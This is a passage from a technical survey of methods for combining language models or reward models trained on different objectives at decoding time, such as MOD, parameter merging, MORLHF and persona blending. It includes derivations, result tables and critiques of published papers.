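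The three possible replies to the student's essay can serve as an example again, with β = 1. The bluntness reward is 0 for the gentle reply, 1 for the mixed one and 2 for the blunt one. A warmth reward might be 2 for the gentle reply, 2 for the mixed one, which is still warm, and 0 for the blunt one.

| Reply | Reference | Warmth expert | Bluntness expert | Product, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
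| gentle | 60% | 65.7% | 27.9% | 50.2% |
| mixed | 30% | 32.8% | 37.9% | 41.4% |
| blunt | 10% | 1.5% | 34.3% | 8.4% |

The two rewards average 1, 1.5 and 1 for the three replies, and training the reference model on that average would give the same probabilities as the last column. The mixed reply is more probable in that column than under either expert because it scores reasonably well on both rewards.

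The derivation requires the experts to share a reference model. If they started from different models, their product also contains a blend of those models. The result is still optimal for the weighted reward, but the penalty keeps it close to that blend rather than to a deliberately chosen reference model.

If the weights sum to a number s other than one, the reference model's exponent is s instead of one. With two experts at full weight, for example, the reference model's probabilities count twice. Multiplying the product by π_ref^(1 − s) corrects this, but requires running the reference model as an extra source.

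Unequal penalty strengths change the weights themselves. Suppose the warmth expert trained with β = 1 and the bluntness expert with β = 0.5. With equal exponents, the product contains 0.5 · r_warm/1 + 0.5 · r_blunt/0.5, so bluntness counts twice as much as warmth, although the developer asked for equal shares. To get the intended weights w_i, the developer has to use the exponents

a_i = w_i · β_i / (w₁β₁ + … + wₙβₙ)

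which are 2/3 for the warmth expert and 1/3 for the bluntness expert. These exponents sum to one, and the blend is optimal under a penalty of the average strength, 0.75. Any other overall strength requires the reference model. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) proves that models trained on one reward at different strengths are all geometric mixtures of the reference model and an aligned model. To convert an expert from β to β′, the program raises its density ratio to the power β/β′ and multiplies the result by the reference model's probability.

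In practice, it is hard to know how strongly each expert was penalised during training. Doubling all of a reward model's scores has the same effect on the ideal expert as halving β, and training that stops early leaves an expert closer to the reference model than the ideal expert would be. A developer who downloads two finished experts therefore can't assume that equal exponents mean equal importance.

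The closed form describes a distribution over whole replies, but MOD chooses greedily. Shi and colleagues justify this with a second theorem. Among all replies whose weighted reward reaches a certain threshold, the reply with the largest product is the most probable under the reference model. If another reply had at least the same reward and a higher reference probability, its product would be larger, which is a contradiction. The threshold is the weighted reward of the winning reply, so the user cannot set it. Finding that reply would require comparing every possible text, and MOD only approximates this search by taking the best token at each step. The researchers list this as a limitation, and the next section examines it.

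The derivation also works for other f-divergences, the family of penalties that includes KL. With the KL divergence reversed, for instance, MOD ranks replies by a weighted harmonic mean of the experts' probabilities. The penalty's slope must become infinite as a probability approaches zero, so that an ideal expert gives every reply a nonzero probability. Without any penalty, the warmth and bluntness experts would each produce only the reply that scored highest on their own reward. Combining them could then not identify a third reply that was a close second on both rewards. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the KL version to diffusion models.

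### The effect of imperfect experts

Real experts never quite reach the closed form. Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss:

V* − V ≤ 2 · exp(C) · L

V, the value of the blend, is its average weighted reward divided by β, minus its KL divergence from the reference model. V* is the best possible value. L is the largest gap, over all replies and experts, between the log probabilities that a trained expert and its ideal version give the same reply. C is an upper limit on how far any expert, trained or ideal, is from the reference model, as measured by KL(π_ref ‖ π_i).

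If no reply's probability is off by more than about a tenth, L is roughly 0.1. With C = 0.5, the blend then loses at most 0.33β in reward. Under this bound, accurate experts close to the reference model make a good blend, but the guarantee is weak for long texts. Errors in log probability add up over tokens, so an expert that is off by 0.01 at each of 200 tokens can have an L of 2, which raises the limit to 6.6β. L also depends on the reply with the largest error, which may be one that no labeller compared.

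An experiment with deliberately undertrained experts was more encouraging. The researchers used DPO to train three Mistral-7B experts, one each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, stopped after three epochs, and blended them equally. A reward model rated responses to 200 prompts on five qualities. The blend averaged 59.5, against 59.0 for the best expert and 57.8 for a model made by averaging the experts' parameters. In three further versions with other f-divergences, the blend always beat the parameter-averaged model but scored slightly below the best expert in two.

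### Merging parameters

The averaged model in that comparison comes from parameter merging, which combines the experts before any text is written:

θ = w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ

Here θ_i stands for all the parameters of expert i. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed this merging method for models tuned on different rewards, and *Personalized Soups* (2023) applied it to users with conflicting preferences. The number of experts needed grows only linearly with the number of preferences. With ten preferences of two options each, training a separate model for every combination would take 1,024 models, while merging would take 20 experts.

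The merged model is a single network of ordinary size, so each token takes one forward pass however many experts were merged. MOD with three experts takes three passes per token. However, two students with different weights need two merged models, whereas MOD can serve both from the same experts. Merging also requires experts with the same architecture and starting parameters, while MOD requires only that they share a tokenizer.

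Shi and colleagues point out that averaging the experts' parameters is equivalent to averaging their logits if the experts differ only in a final linear layer. The equivalence no longer holds when they differ in earlier layers, because parameters in different layers multiply one another. Their proof uses a network with two layers and three possible replies. Each expert has one parameter equal to 1 in each layer, which gives its own reply a logit of 1. If an expert's share of the merged model is one half, both parameters fall to one half, and the logit falls to one quarter.

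With weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 on the three rewards, the optimal logits are a third apart. The merged model's logits are the squares of the experts' shares, which must sum to one. Even the smallest squares that are a third apart, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, would need shares of 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which sum to more than one. So no choice of shares makes the merged model optimal, while MOD gives logits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 directly.

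This proves that merging can miss the optimum, but not that it often does. The researchers also took two T5-Large models, tuned for relevance and factuality, and reversed the signs of two sets of attention parameters in one of them. Because the two sets are multiplied together, the signs cancel and the model's output stays the same, but merging the two models worked noticeably worse than it had before the change. Ordinary fine-tuning from the same starting model is unlikely to flip signs this way.

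*LEMUR* (2026) reports a less artificial failure, although not in language. Two controllers for MO-Cheetah, a simulated running task, started from the same initial parameters but were trained on different rewards. Averaging them produced a controller that did poorly on both rewards. The paper suggests that merging works only while fine-tuned models stay in a connected region of good parameters. Expert language models probably have an advantage, since they all start from the same capable model and stay close to it. However, *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that merging very different experts can produce a model that does badly on every objective.

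Even when a good merged model exists, merging models in proportion to the user's preference weights may not produce it. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) found that using the preference weights directly lost as much as 24.7% of the attainable score on a summarisation task.

### Retraining for each weighting

The direct alternative is multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), in which the developer adds up the reward models' scores using the chosen weights and trains a model on the total with ordinary reinforcement learning.

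Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) pursues the same goal using comparisons. Suppose labellers have compared pairs of replies for bluntness, and the developer already has a warmth expert whose density ratio supplies a warmth reward. Write Δ for the difference between the preferred and the rejected reply in a pair. A model that is optimal for the weighted reward satisfies

β · Δ log(π/π_ref) = w_blunt · Δr_blunt + w_warm · Δr_warm

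Subtracting the warmth term and dividing by w_blunt gives the difference in bluntness reward. MODPO puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model on the bluntness comparisons, much as DPO does.

Both methods optimise the requested balance directly, so researchers often treat their results as an upper bound for methods that need less compute, but they require a separate training run for every weighting. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured the compute required for LLaMA-2-7B with two objectives. Eleven MORLHF runs, one per weighting, took 102 GPU-hours, compared with 18.5 for training and merging two experts. MOD also needs one expert per objective, so its training should take a similar amount of compute to merging.

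### How MOD performed

In their first two experiments, Shi and colleagues made the reference model by supervised fine-tuning of LLaMA2-7B and trained the experts with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used the same reward models to train the experts and to score the results on 2,000 test prompts.

The first task was to summarise Reddit posts, with one expert for summary quality and one for faithfulness to the post. MOD's frontier generally lay above those of both merging and MORLHF. An ideal MORLHF run would do at least as well as any blend on the objective it was trained for, so the actual MORLHF runs had probably fallen short of their optimum.

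The second task, Helpful Assistant, used dialogue and three expert models, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. MOD beat merging on every pair of objectives, but did worse than MORLHF when balancing harmlessness against humour. With all three objectives weighted equally, the scores were as follows.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness expert | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
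| Harmlessness expert | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour expert | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The paper's headline gain of 12.8% over parameter merging is the difference between reward scores of 0.44 and 0.39. The percentage means little because these scores have no natural zero. Adding one point to every score would reduce the gain to 3.6%. Merging also did better at three of the ten mixed weightings tested, and all three gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4.

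A bigger problem is that the humour expert alone has a higher mean than either blend. At all ten mixed weightings, some single expert has a higher weighted score than both MOD and merging. This does not contradict the theory, which concerns reward minus the KL penalty, because a single expert may score higher by moving further from the reference model. But the weighted reward alone gives no reason to blend these models. Drawing one of the three experts at random for each reply would average 0.41, almost as much as MOD. The argument for blending must be that users want the qualities together in one reply. MOD's replies score about one point lower on humour than the humour expert's, but they are somewhat more helpful and slightly more harmless.

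For the Safety Alignment task, the reference model was Alpaca-7B, and the experts were trained with DPO on 10,000 pairs of replies, labeled separately for which reply was better and which was safer. Reward models scored the outputs on 200 prompts, and MOD again generally beat merging, under KL and three other f-divergences. MODPO, which works only with KL, did slightly better than MOD. MOD's harmlessness score fell steadily as the safety expert's weight dropped below zero, so negative weights can reverse a safety objective.

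The last experiment combined three models from the TÜLU family. CodeTÜLU-2-7B was trained for programming with supervised fine-tuning, and the two 13B models were trained with DPO, one on safety-related dialogue (HH) and one on general feedback (Ultra). The tests covered varied reasoning problems (BBH), school mathematics (GSM), toxic output (Toxigen, where lower is better) and programming problems solved at the first attempt (Codex).

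| Model or blend | BBH | GSM | Toxigen | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTÜLU-2-7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| TÜLU-2-HH-13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| TÜLU-2-Ultra-13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| MOD, weights 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |
| MOD, equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 22.0 |

Shi and colleagues report that the first blend improved on CodeTÜLU alone by 7.9% to 33.3% in reasoning, mathematics and programming. However, CodeTÜLU is the weakest of the three models at mathematics, and both 13B models beat the blend on the mathematics benchmark GSM. The blend did solve more reasoning and programming problems than any of its source models. Weighting the models equally improved reasoning further but lowered the programming score below those of all three models.

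The derivation does not strictly cover this experiment, because the models differ in size and do not share a reference. The results are evidence that product blends can work outside the conditions of the proof, but the proof gives no way to predict which weights will work. The researchers tried three sets of weights for these models, which they say they did not choose carefully.

### Later comparisons

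Kong and colleagues did not clearly reproduce MOD's lead over merging when they tested both methods on LLaMA-2-7B, with experts for helpfulness and safety. The two methods' results fell along the same curve between the experts, and Rewarded Soups was the strongest of the existing methods that let users change the objectives' weights without retraining. Kong and colleagues ran MOD only once, so they could have missed a small advantage. On a summarisation task, most methods produced nearly the same frontier. At this model size, the extra forward passes MOD needs may bring little benefit, even though merging lacks MOD's theoretical guarantee.

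Kong and colleagues also identify a weakness of fixed weights in any such blend. Harmless and dangerous questions involve different trade-offs between helpfulness and safety, so the best shares for one can be poor for the other. Their system keeps the experts unchanged and adds a small network that sets each expert's share at every layer, based on the current activations. An evolutionary search produces a collection of these networks, and the system picks the one that best fits the user's weights. Among the methods with adjustable weights, the system had the best average weighted score on all three tasks, although MORLHF remained ahead on dialogue. The search optimised for scores from the same reward models that later evaluated the results, but a language model judge's ratings largely matched those scores on the safety task.

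*MATO* (2026) compares MOD with prompting. As the weight moved from helpfulness to humour, MOD and MORLHF produced smooth, evenly spread frontiers, but they generally scored lower overall than writing the desired weights into the prompt. The researchers suspect this is because the test prompts differed from the experts' training data. Prompting scored well, but its results were unevenly spread and hard to steer. Their own method gives each preference its own logits and adjusts the weights during generation, which produced a much better frontier than the prompting methods.

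Lee and colleagues object that merging and MOD produce intermediate balances by a formula, without optimising them. They trained a single LLaMA-2-7B model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and focused the training on whichever weightings the model was handling worst. This took 9 GPU-hours, less than half as many as training two experts, and the model needs only one forward pass per token. It matched or beat MORLHF and Rewarded Soups on most tasks. Bone Soups, a form of merging whose experts train on uneven mixtures of the rewards, was about as good at balancing humour with helpfulness. They did not compare their model with MOD.

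The same percentages in a prompt barely affected the untrained base model, whose replies covered only a quarter to a fifth of the trained model's range. Shi and colleagues' complaint that prompts give imprecise control therefore applies more to ordinary models than to models trained to follow weights in a prompt. The trained model could also balance a pair of objectives it had not been optimised for, once the prompt named them. But this approach requires reward models and a training run, whereas MOD can combine finished models whose rewards and training data the developer has never seen, as it did with the TÜLU models.

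## Sampling whole passages from several personalities

The proof behind MOD concerns whole replies, but the program chooses one token at a time. Blending whole replies can give different results from blending token by token, even with the same experts and weights. Suppose the kindly supervisor and the curt one each begin a reply with "Overall" half the time and with "First" the other half. After "Overall", the kindly one writes "promising" 90% of the time and "weak" 10%, and the curt one does the reverse. After "First", each writes "check" (the references) half the time and "cut" (the introduction) the other half.

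| Reply | Kindly supervisor | Curt supervisor | Token-level product | Whole-text product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, promising | 45% | 5% | 25% | 18.75% |
| Overall, weak | 5% | 45% | 25% | 18.75% |
| First, check | 25% | 25% | 25% | 31.25% |
| First, cut | 25% | 25% | 25% | 31.25% |

Applied token by token, the product blend with equal weights begins with "Overall" half the time, because both supervisors do. The whole-text product instead multiplies the probabilities of finished replies. Each "Overall" reply gets √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 and each "First" reply gets 0.25. These values add up to 0.8 across the four replies, so "Overall" begins 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%, of replies.

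The difference comes from the rescaling. After "Overall", the products for the two possible next words add up to only 0.6, because the supervisors disagree, while after "First" they add up to 1. The token-level blend divides by these sums, so they don't affect the opening's probability, but in the whole-text blend they do, and an opening that leads to a disagreement loses probability.

Greedy choice can make this worse. If both supervisors began with "Overall" 51% of the time, MOD would always choose that word and end with a reply whose product is 0.153, although either reply beginning with "First" would have had a product of 0.245.

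Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found the same problem in real text. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the two distributions, hoping to get people who are both. They then scored 200 completions with the token-level product and with the whole-text product. The token-level product scored "a great guy" too high, because "a" is a plausible next word after either prompt, and "Carl Sagan" too low. To check these scores, they also scored the completions with a single prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author. Those probabilities correlated at 0.958 with the whole-text product and at 0.090 with the token-level one, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is one pair of prompts on a small, old model, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But it suggests that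 blending personas token by token is likely to produce bland wording that suits every persona at first but doesn't lead to anything specific.

Chan and colleagues also place the mixture and the product blend in one family, the generalised means:

P(x) = (w₁ · P₁(x)^τ + … + wₙ · Pₙ(x)^τ)^(1/τ) / Z

Here τ is not the softmax temperature. At τ = 1 the formula is the mixture, and as τ approaches 0 it becomes the product blend. As τ goes to −∞ it takes the smallest of the probabilities, like Dekoninck and colleagues' intersection, and as τ goes to +∞ it takes the largest, like their union. For the supervisors' four replies, the share that begins with "Overall" is 17% with the smallest probability, 37.5% with the product, 50% with the mixture and 64% with the largest. Lower values of τ therefore make openings that lead to disagreement less likely.

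### Rejection sampling

A program can sample from a whole-text mixture by drawing one persona for each reply. The whole-text product has no such shortcut, since its normaliser is a sum over every possible reply. Rejection sampling gets around this. The program drafts a reply from an easier distribution, called the proposal, and then keeps it with probability

target(x) / (M · proposal(x))

M must be at least as large as the ratio of target to proposal for every possible reply. The program discards more of the replies that the proposal produces too often, so the ones it keeps follow the target exactly. The target does not have to sum to one, because M can include any constant factor.

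In the supervisor example, the token-level blend can serve as the proposal, which gives each reply a probability of 25%. The unnormalised target is 0.15 for each "Overall" reply and 0.25 for each "First" reply. The ratios of target to proposal are therefore 0.6 and 1, so M can be 1. The program keeps every "First" reply and 60% of the "Overall" replies. If 100 drafts contain 50 of each kind, it keeps 50 "First" replies and 30 "Overall" replies, so 37.5% of the kept replies are "Overall" replies.

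If M were 0.6, the program would keep every draft and return the token-level blend. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) explains that, more generally, the accepted samples do not follow the target when M is not a true upper bound, and the program needs many drafts when M is large. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) notes that it is often difficult or impossible to find a proposal that bounds the target everywhere. Its method works with an imperfect bound and estimates the resulting loss of accuracy.

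Longer passages are also harder to sample. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a related method, which draws several candidates and picks one at random, with higher-reward candidates more likely to be picked. The number of candidates needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with their length. If it doubled with each extra token, a 21-token passage would need about a million times as many candidates as a single token.

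Shorter blocks take less computation, but the test doesn't account for the text after the block. According to *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), rejection at every step can still target the right distribution for the complete output if the program has a good estimate of the future reward from each partial output. Even then, the number of drafts can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards relative to the temperature, which makes strong steering impractical.

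### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo selects among candidate replies as they are being written. The program writes many partial replies, called particles, in parallel and updates each one's weight after every token. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it resamples by copying the promising ones and dropping the rest.

When the token-level product is the proposal, a particle's weight is the running product of the sums that token-level blending discards. If 50 of 100 particles for the supervisors' reply begin with "Overall", those 50 each have a weight of 0.6 after the second word, and the others each have a weight of 1. After resampling in proportion to weight, about 37.5% of the particles begin with "Overall". With more particles, the result gets closer to the whole-text blend.

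Chan and colleagues tested this with ten particles on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Phi-4 (14B), blending either two prompts on one model or two models with one prompt. The tasks were database queries, school mathematics, word sorting, JSON documents and multiple-choice questions. Blends usually beat the better of their two sources, except on the multiple-choice questions. Taking the smallest probability worked best overall, and multiplying the probabilities also beat methods that average token probabilities. For both rules, accuracy mostly rose as the samples came closer to the whole-text target.

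A whole-text mixture can't beat its best source on tasks like these. Each reply comes from a single source, so the mixture's expected accuracy is the weighted average of the sources' accuracies. The same limit applies to any score that a judge gives to one reply at a time, including a score for matching a persona.

With ten particles, the program writes ten replies for every one it delivers, although it can write them in parallel. The method can also combine models with different tokenizers by working on bytes instead of tokens, which takes more steps. Chan and colleagues did not test it on dialogue or creative writing, so the case for using it on personas still rests on theory and the physicist example.

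### How Multi-Personality Generation works

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Personality Generation of LLMs at Decoding-time*, apply rejection sampling directly to personality, four tokens at a time. They use DPO to train an expert copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each trait. For MBTI types, they use four experts, for extraversion, sensing, thinking and judging. Training changes only small add-on matrices (LoRA), so the experts can share the base model's parameters.

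The method, which they call Multi-Personality Generation (MPG), treats each expert's density ratio as a measure of how well a passage fits the trait. Its sampler, SCR, repeats these steps:

1. The reference model drafts a chunk of four tokens, at a temperature of 0.7 and with nucleus sampling at 90%.
2. Each expert computes the probability of the chunk, and the program divides this by the reference model's probability to get the density ratio r_i.
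3. The program adds up the ratios, each multiplied by its weight α_i, to get a score.
4. It keeps the chunk with probability score/M, or always if the score exceeds M.
5. If the chunk fails, the program tests its first three tokens, then the first two, then the first one, and keeps the longest piece that passes.
6. If nothing passes, it draws single tokens from the reference model until one does.

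For example, suppose a chunk is twice as probable under one expert as under the reference model, and half as probable under a second expert. With both weights at one, the score is 2.5, and if M is 5, the program keeps the chunk half the time.

Nobody knows the true upper bound on the score, so SCR uses an estimate, M. M starts at a preset value for the first 20 accepted pieces. After that, it is 1.2 times the highest of the last 20 scores, and it stops changing when those scores hardly vary. As printed, the algorithm restarts this count for each reply, so the preset value could apply to the first 80 of the 128 tokens allowed in the speed test.

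### The acceptance test and the product blend

Chen and colleagues start from the same closed form as Shi and colleagues. For experts trained with the usual KL penalty, that form implies

log(target/reference) = α₁ · log r₁ + … + αₙ · log rₙ + constant

Undoing the logarithm gives r₁^α₁ · … · rₙ^αₙ, the density ratio of a product blend. The paper drops this step, on the grounds that it does not change the order of the candidates. It then replaces the weighted sum of log ratios with a weighted sum of the ratios themselves, α₁r₁ + … + αₙrₙ, and says the two sums are proportional.

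MPG's weighted sum of ratios is not proportional to the weight a product blend would give each draft. Rejection sampling requires the correct ratios between candidates, so preserving their order would not be enough. Suppose two experts have equal weights of one half. One draft is four times as probable under expert A as under the reference model, and a quarter as probable under expert B. Another draft is as probable under both experts as under the reference. The weighted sum of log ratios is zero for both drafts, so a product blend would keep them equally often. The weighted sum of ratios is 2.125 for the first draft and 1 for the second, so MPG would keep the first more than twice as often, even though it is less probable under expert B than under the reference.

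Multiplying the score by the reference model's probability shows what distribution the accepted text should follow:

π_ref · (α₁ · π₁/π_ref + … + αₙ · πₙ/π_ref) = α₁ · π₁ + … + αₙ · πₙ

The reference model cancels out, leaving a mixture of the experts. This is a deduction from the published equations, and the released code may work differently. Chen and colleagues last revised the paper on 15 January 2026, and there is no correction in its revision history.

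The mixture also starts over with every chunk, because the test uses each expert's probability for the new tokens only and returns to the same weights each time. With positive weights, a much simpler program would have the same target. It would pick one expert at random in proportion to the weights, let it write four tokens, and pick again, with no reference model or rejections. The result could also read as if two supervisors were taking turns writing it, the same fault that the earlier supervisor example showed in fixed-weight mixtures.

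In a mixture, unlike in a product blend, only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Doubling every weight doubles every score, and M has to double as well, so the text stays the same.

### Why the reference model still matters

In Chen and colleagues' role-play tests, SCR's score changes with the reference model, even though the experts and their equal weights stay the same. If SCR sampled exactly from its target, the choice of reference model would affect its speed but not its text, so these scores indicate that its sampling is inexact.

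| Reference model | Score alone | Score with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.607 | 3.911 |
| Single-trait DPO expert | 4.066 | 4.167 |
| Specialised role-play model | 4.257 | 4.317 |

The scores are out of five. GPT-4o judged the first two rows, and the paper does not name the judge for the last. In each case, SCR scores somewhat higher than the model that drafts the text, and the gap shrinks as that model gets better.

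Several features of the sampler could explain this. The program drafts at a temperature of 0.7 and removes unlikely tokens with nucleus sampling, so the drafts don't follow the distribution in the denominator of the density ratios, and the cancellation fails. The removed tokens can never appear, however much probability the experts give them. The cancellation also fails if the code keeps the original base model in the denominator while another model writes the drafts.

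M was probably also too small. Over text drafted by the reference model, an expert's density ratio averages one, so the average score is about the sum of the weights. The acceptance rate can be at most that average divided by M. In Chen and colleagues' speed test, SCR rejected 30% of its drafts, so M was at most about 1.43 times the average score. It would be a valid bound only if no chunk scored more than 43% above average. Another sampler in the same test, which accepts or rejects whole replies, rejected only 60% of them. Its bound would be valid only if no reply of up to 128 tokens scored above 2.5 times the average. That is hard to believe of trained experts, because small differences multiply over that many tokens. When M is too small, too many drafts are accepted and the text stays close to the reference model's.

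Reusing the start of a rejected chunk has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues say that SCR preserves the correctness of rejection sampling, but rejected chunks are not a fair sample of the reference model's output. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin a chunk with "Overall" or "First", the scores for these words are 1.5 and 0.5, and M is 2. The target probability of "Overall" is 75%. The first test keeps three quarters of the chunks that begin with "Overall" and one quarter of the others, so three quarters of the rejected chunks begin with "First". Testing only the first words of these rejected chunks accepts equal numbers of both. With two-token chunks, "Overall" ends up at 70%. The error is modest here, but it always shifts the result towards the reference model. Discarding the rejected chunk and drawing a fresh token would avoid the error but require more computation.

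With a small change, MPG could target the product blend: it would sum the weighted log ratios and exponentiate the result. When it tests chunks, this version would account for disagreements up to four tokens ahead. In the two-word supervisor example, it would reach the whole-text answer of 37.5%. But a product of ratios can also be very large, so finding M would still be a problem.

### MBTI scores

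The sampler's output can be good whatever its target. Chen and colleagues tested three personality types, ESTP, INFJ and ENTJ, on open questions, multiple-choice questions and items from the 16Personalities test. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, instructed not to reward answers that simply name the type, rated each answer from one to five for style, way of thinking, behaviour and naturalness. The table shows GPT-4o's averages for each set, then the overall averages from both judges.

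| Method | Open questions | Multiple choice | 16Personalities | Overall, GPT-4o | Overall, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.451 | 2.811 | 2.989 | 3.084 | 3.368 |
| Prompting | 3.535 | 2.902 | 3.076 | 3.171 | 3.493 |
| Single-trait experts, averaged | 3.813 | 2.044 | 3.486 | 3.114 | 3.353 |
| Parameter merging | 3.685 | 2.916 | 3.094 | 3.232 | 3.648 |
| MOD | 3.886 | 1.819 | 3.565 | 3.090 | 3.303 |
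| SCR, base model as reference | 3.792 | 3.058 | 3.163 | 3.338 | 3.674 |
| SCR, single-trait expert as reference | 4.241 | 2.846 | 3.792 | 3.626 | 3.919 |

The paper's headline gain of 16% to 18% is the last row's improvement over the first, an untuned model. The gain over parameter merging, the best existing method overall, is 12% with GPT-4o as judge and 7% with DeepSeek-R1. SCR with a single-trait reference also beats MOD on all three sets, by 0.23 to 0.36 points on the two that aren't multiple choice.

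MOD's low overall score comes entirely from the multiple-choice questions, where it scores a full point below the untuned model. On the other two sets, it beats every method except SCR with a single-trait reference. SCR with the base model as reference ranks above MOD overall only because of the multiple-choice questions.

Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the single-trait experts, which also do badly on multiple choice, probably because they were trained to write free-form replies. In their account, MOD adds the experts' logits directly, while SCR takes its drafts from a more robust reference model, which limits the drop in performance. This fits the version of SCR that uses the base model as reference. It does not explain why SCR scores 2.846 with a single-trait expert as reference, when those experts average 2.044 on their own. An exact sampler from a whole-text mixture would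 score between its experts, so the higher score must come from the sampler's departures from the mixture, the chunk-by-chunk switching or the choice of weights.

### The weights for INFJ

Chen and colleagues tuned the weights step by step, using the model's accuracy on each MBTI dimension in the multiple-choice set. Multiple-choice questions of the same kind made up a third of the overall score. They describe this tuning only for their own method, so part of its lead on those questions may come from the tuning rather than the sampler. But they report that SCR also improves on the base model with untuned weights, and they used equal weights for the role-play results.

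For ESTP, the tuning mostly raised weights, and accuracy went up. For INFJ, early adjustments lowered accuracy on three dimensions, and the process ended with these weights:

| Expert | Weight | Direction that INFJ calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1 | away (introverted) |
| Sensing | 0 | away (intuitive) |
| Thinking | −9 | away (feeling) |
| Judging | −3 | towards (judging) |

Only the weight for thinking has the expected sign. The weights for extraversion and judging have the opposite sign, and sensing has no influence. Chen and colleagues describe negative weights as a way to handle conflicts between dimensions. The tuning may have found a combination that happens to give the right answers to the multiple-choice questions, and a reader could not infer the requested personality from the weights. In Liu and colleagues' sentiment experiment, pushing away from one end of the scale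 did little to produce the other, which is another reason for caution.

The weights look even stranger in the published score. SCR always rejects a chunk that scores below zero, and a chunk that all four experts find exactly as probable as the reference model does scores 1 − 9 − 3 = −11. To pass, a chunk's probability under the extraversion expert has to exceed nine times its probability under the thinking expert plus three times its probability under the judging expert. Few ordinary chunks would qualify, and if no single token did, the last step of the algorithm would never end. A product blend would neither favour nor penalise the same neutral chunk, whatever the weights. The weights would make more sense if the code combined log ratios, but nothing in the paper suggests that it does.

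### Role-play and perplexity

In the role-play test, the model plays a human user with a given profile and personality who is chatting with an assistant. Chen and colleagues used two experts, which presumably cover the profile and the personality. The same two judges rated how well each message fitted the profile and the personality, and how human it sounded. The researchers also measured perplexity but did not name the model that computed it.

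| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.607 | 3.765 | 44.0 |
| Prompting | 3.802 | 3.895 | 41.9 |
| Single-trait experts, averaged | 4.066 | 4.137 | 48.3 |
| Parameter merging | 3.896 | 3.976 | 43.6 |
| MOD | 4.166 | 4.241 | 47.2 |
| SCR, base model as reference | 3.911 | 3.990 | 36.7 |
| SCR, single-trait expert as reference | 4.167 | 4.230 | 43.3 |

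The best version of SCR nearly ties with MOD, leading by 0.001 points with GPT-4o as judge and trailing by 0.011 with DeepSeek-R1. The large lead on MBTI therefore doesn't carry over to a task without multiple-choice questions or tuned weights. The training set has annotations from ChatGPT-4o, which may have raised the scores of all the tuned models when GPT-4o was the judge, but DeepSeek-R1 ranks the methods in nearly the same order.

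With a single-trait reference, SCR's perplexity is 8% lower than MOD's. With the base model as reference, SCR's perplexity is lower than the base model's own, but its persona scores are well below MOD's. Chen and colleagues suggest that density ratios give more coherent text than adding logits at each token. Part of the difference could come from SCR's use of a lower temperature and nucleus sampling when drafting, since both favour predictable words. The judges' scores for human-likeness differed little, with GPT-4o giving SCR 4.192 and MOD 4.170.

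Both judges scored the specialised role-play model from the earlier comparison higher on its own than any blend of the DPO experts. On the MBTI task, SCR raised a specialised model's score from 3.871 to 3.947. A developer who can find a suitable finished model may gain more from choosing it than from blending.

### Speed

Chen and colleagues timed the methods on 100 role-play prompts, with two experts and replies of up to 128 tokens.

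| Method | Tokens per second | Model runs per token | Rejected drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 120 | 1.0 | – |
| Parameter merging | 118 | about 1.0 | – |
| MOD | 60 | 2.0 | – |
| Rejection of whole replies | 11 | 10.0 | 60% |
| Rejection of single tokens | 30 | 4.62 | 25% |
| SCR | 97 | 1.4 | 30% |

SCR is about nine times as fast as rejecting whole replies, because rejecting a chunk wastes at most four tokens. It is also faster than testing single tokens, because each expert can check a whole chunk in one run. All the multi-model methods slow down with four experts, but SCR is still two to ten times as fast as the others.

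The comparison with MOD is less clear. Drafting four tokens takes four runs of the reference model, and checking them takes one run of each of the two experts. That makes six runs, or 1.5 per token, even if the program never rejects anything. The reported 1.4 is possible only if the experts' simultaneous runs are counted as one. MOD's experts could also run simultaneously on separate hardware, but MOD's speed was exactly half the base model's, which suggests that they ran one after the other. Some of SCR's advantage may therefore come from how the researchers scheduled the runs. The simpler program that picks an expert at random for each chunk would need about one run per token, and according to the published equations it would sample from the same target.

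## Guiding one frozen model with several reward models

MOD and MPG both need a tuned copy of the language model for every trait. Few developers can afford to tune even one copy of a model with 65 billion parameters. Reward-guided decoding keeps the large model frozen, meaning its parameters never change. The frozen model generates candidates for the next token, and a separate reward model for each trait or objective raises or lowers each candidate's probability.

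The target is the closed form from preference training, with a weighted sum of rewards in place of a single one:

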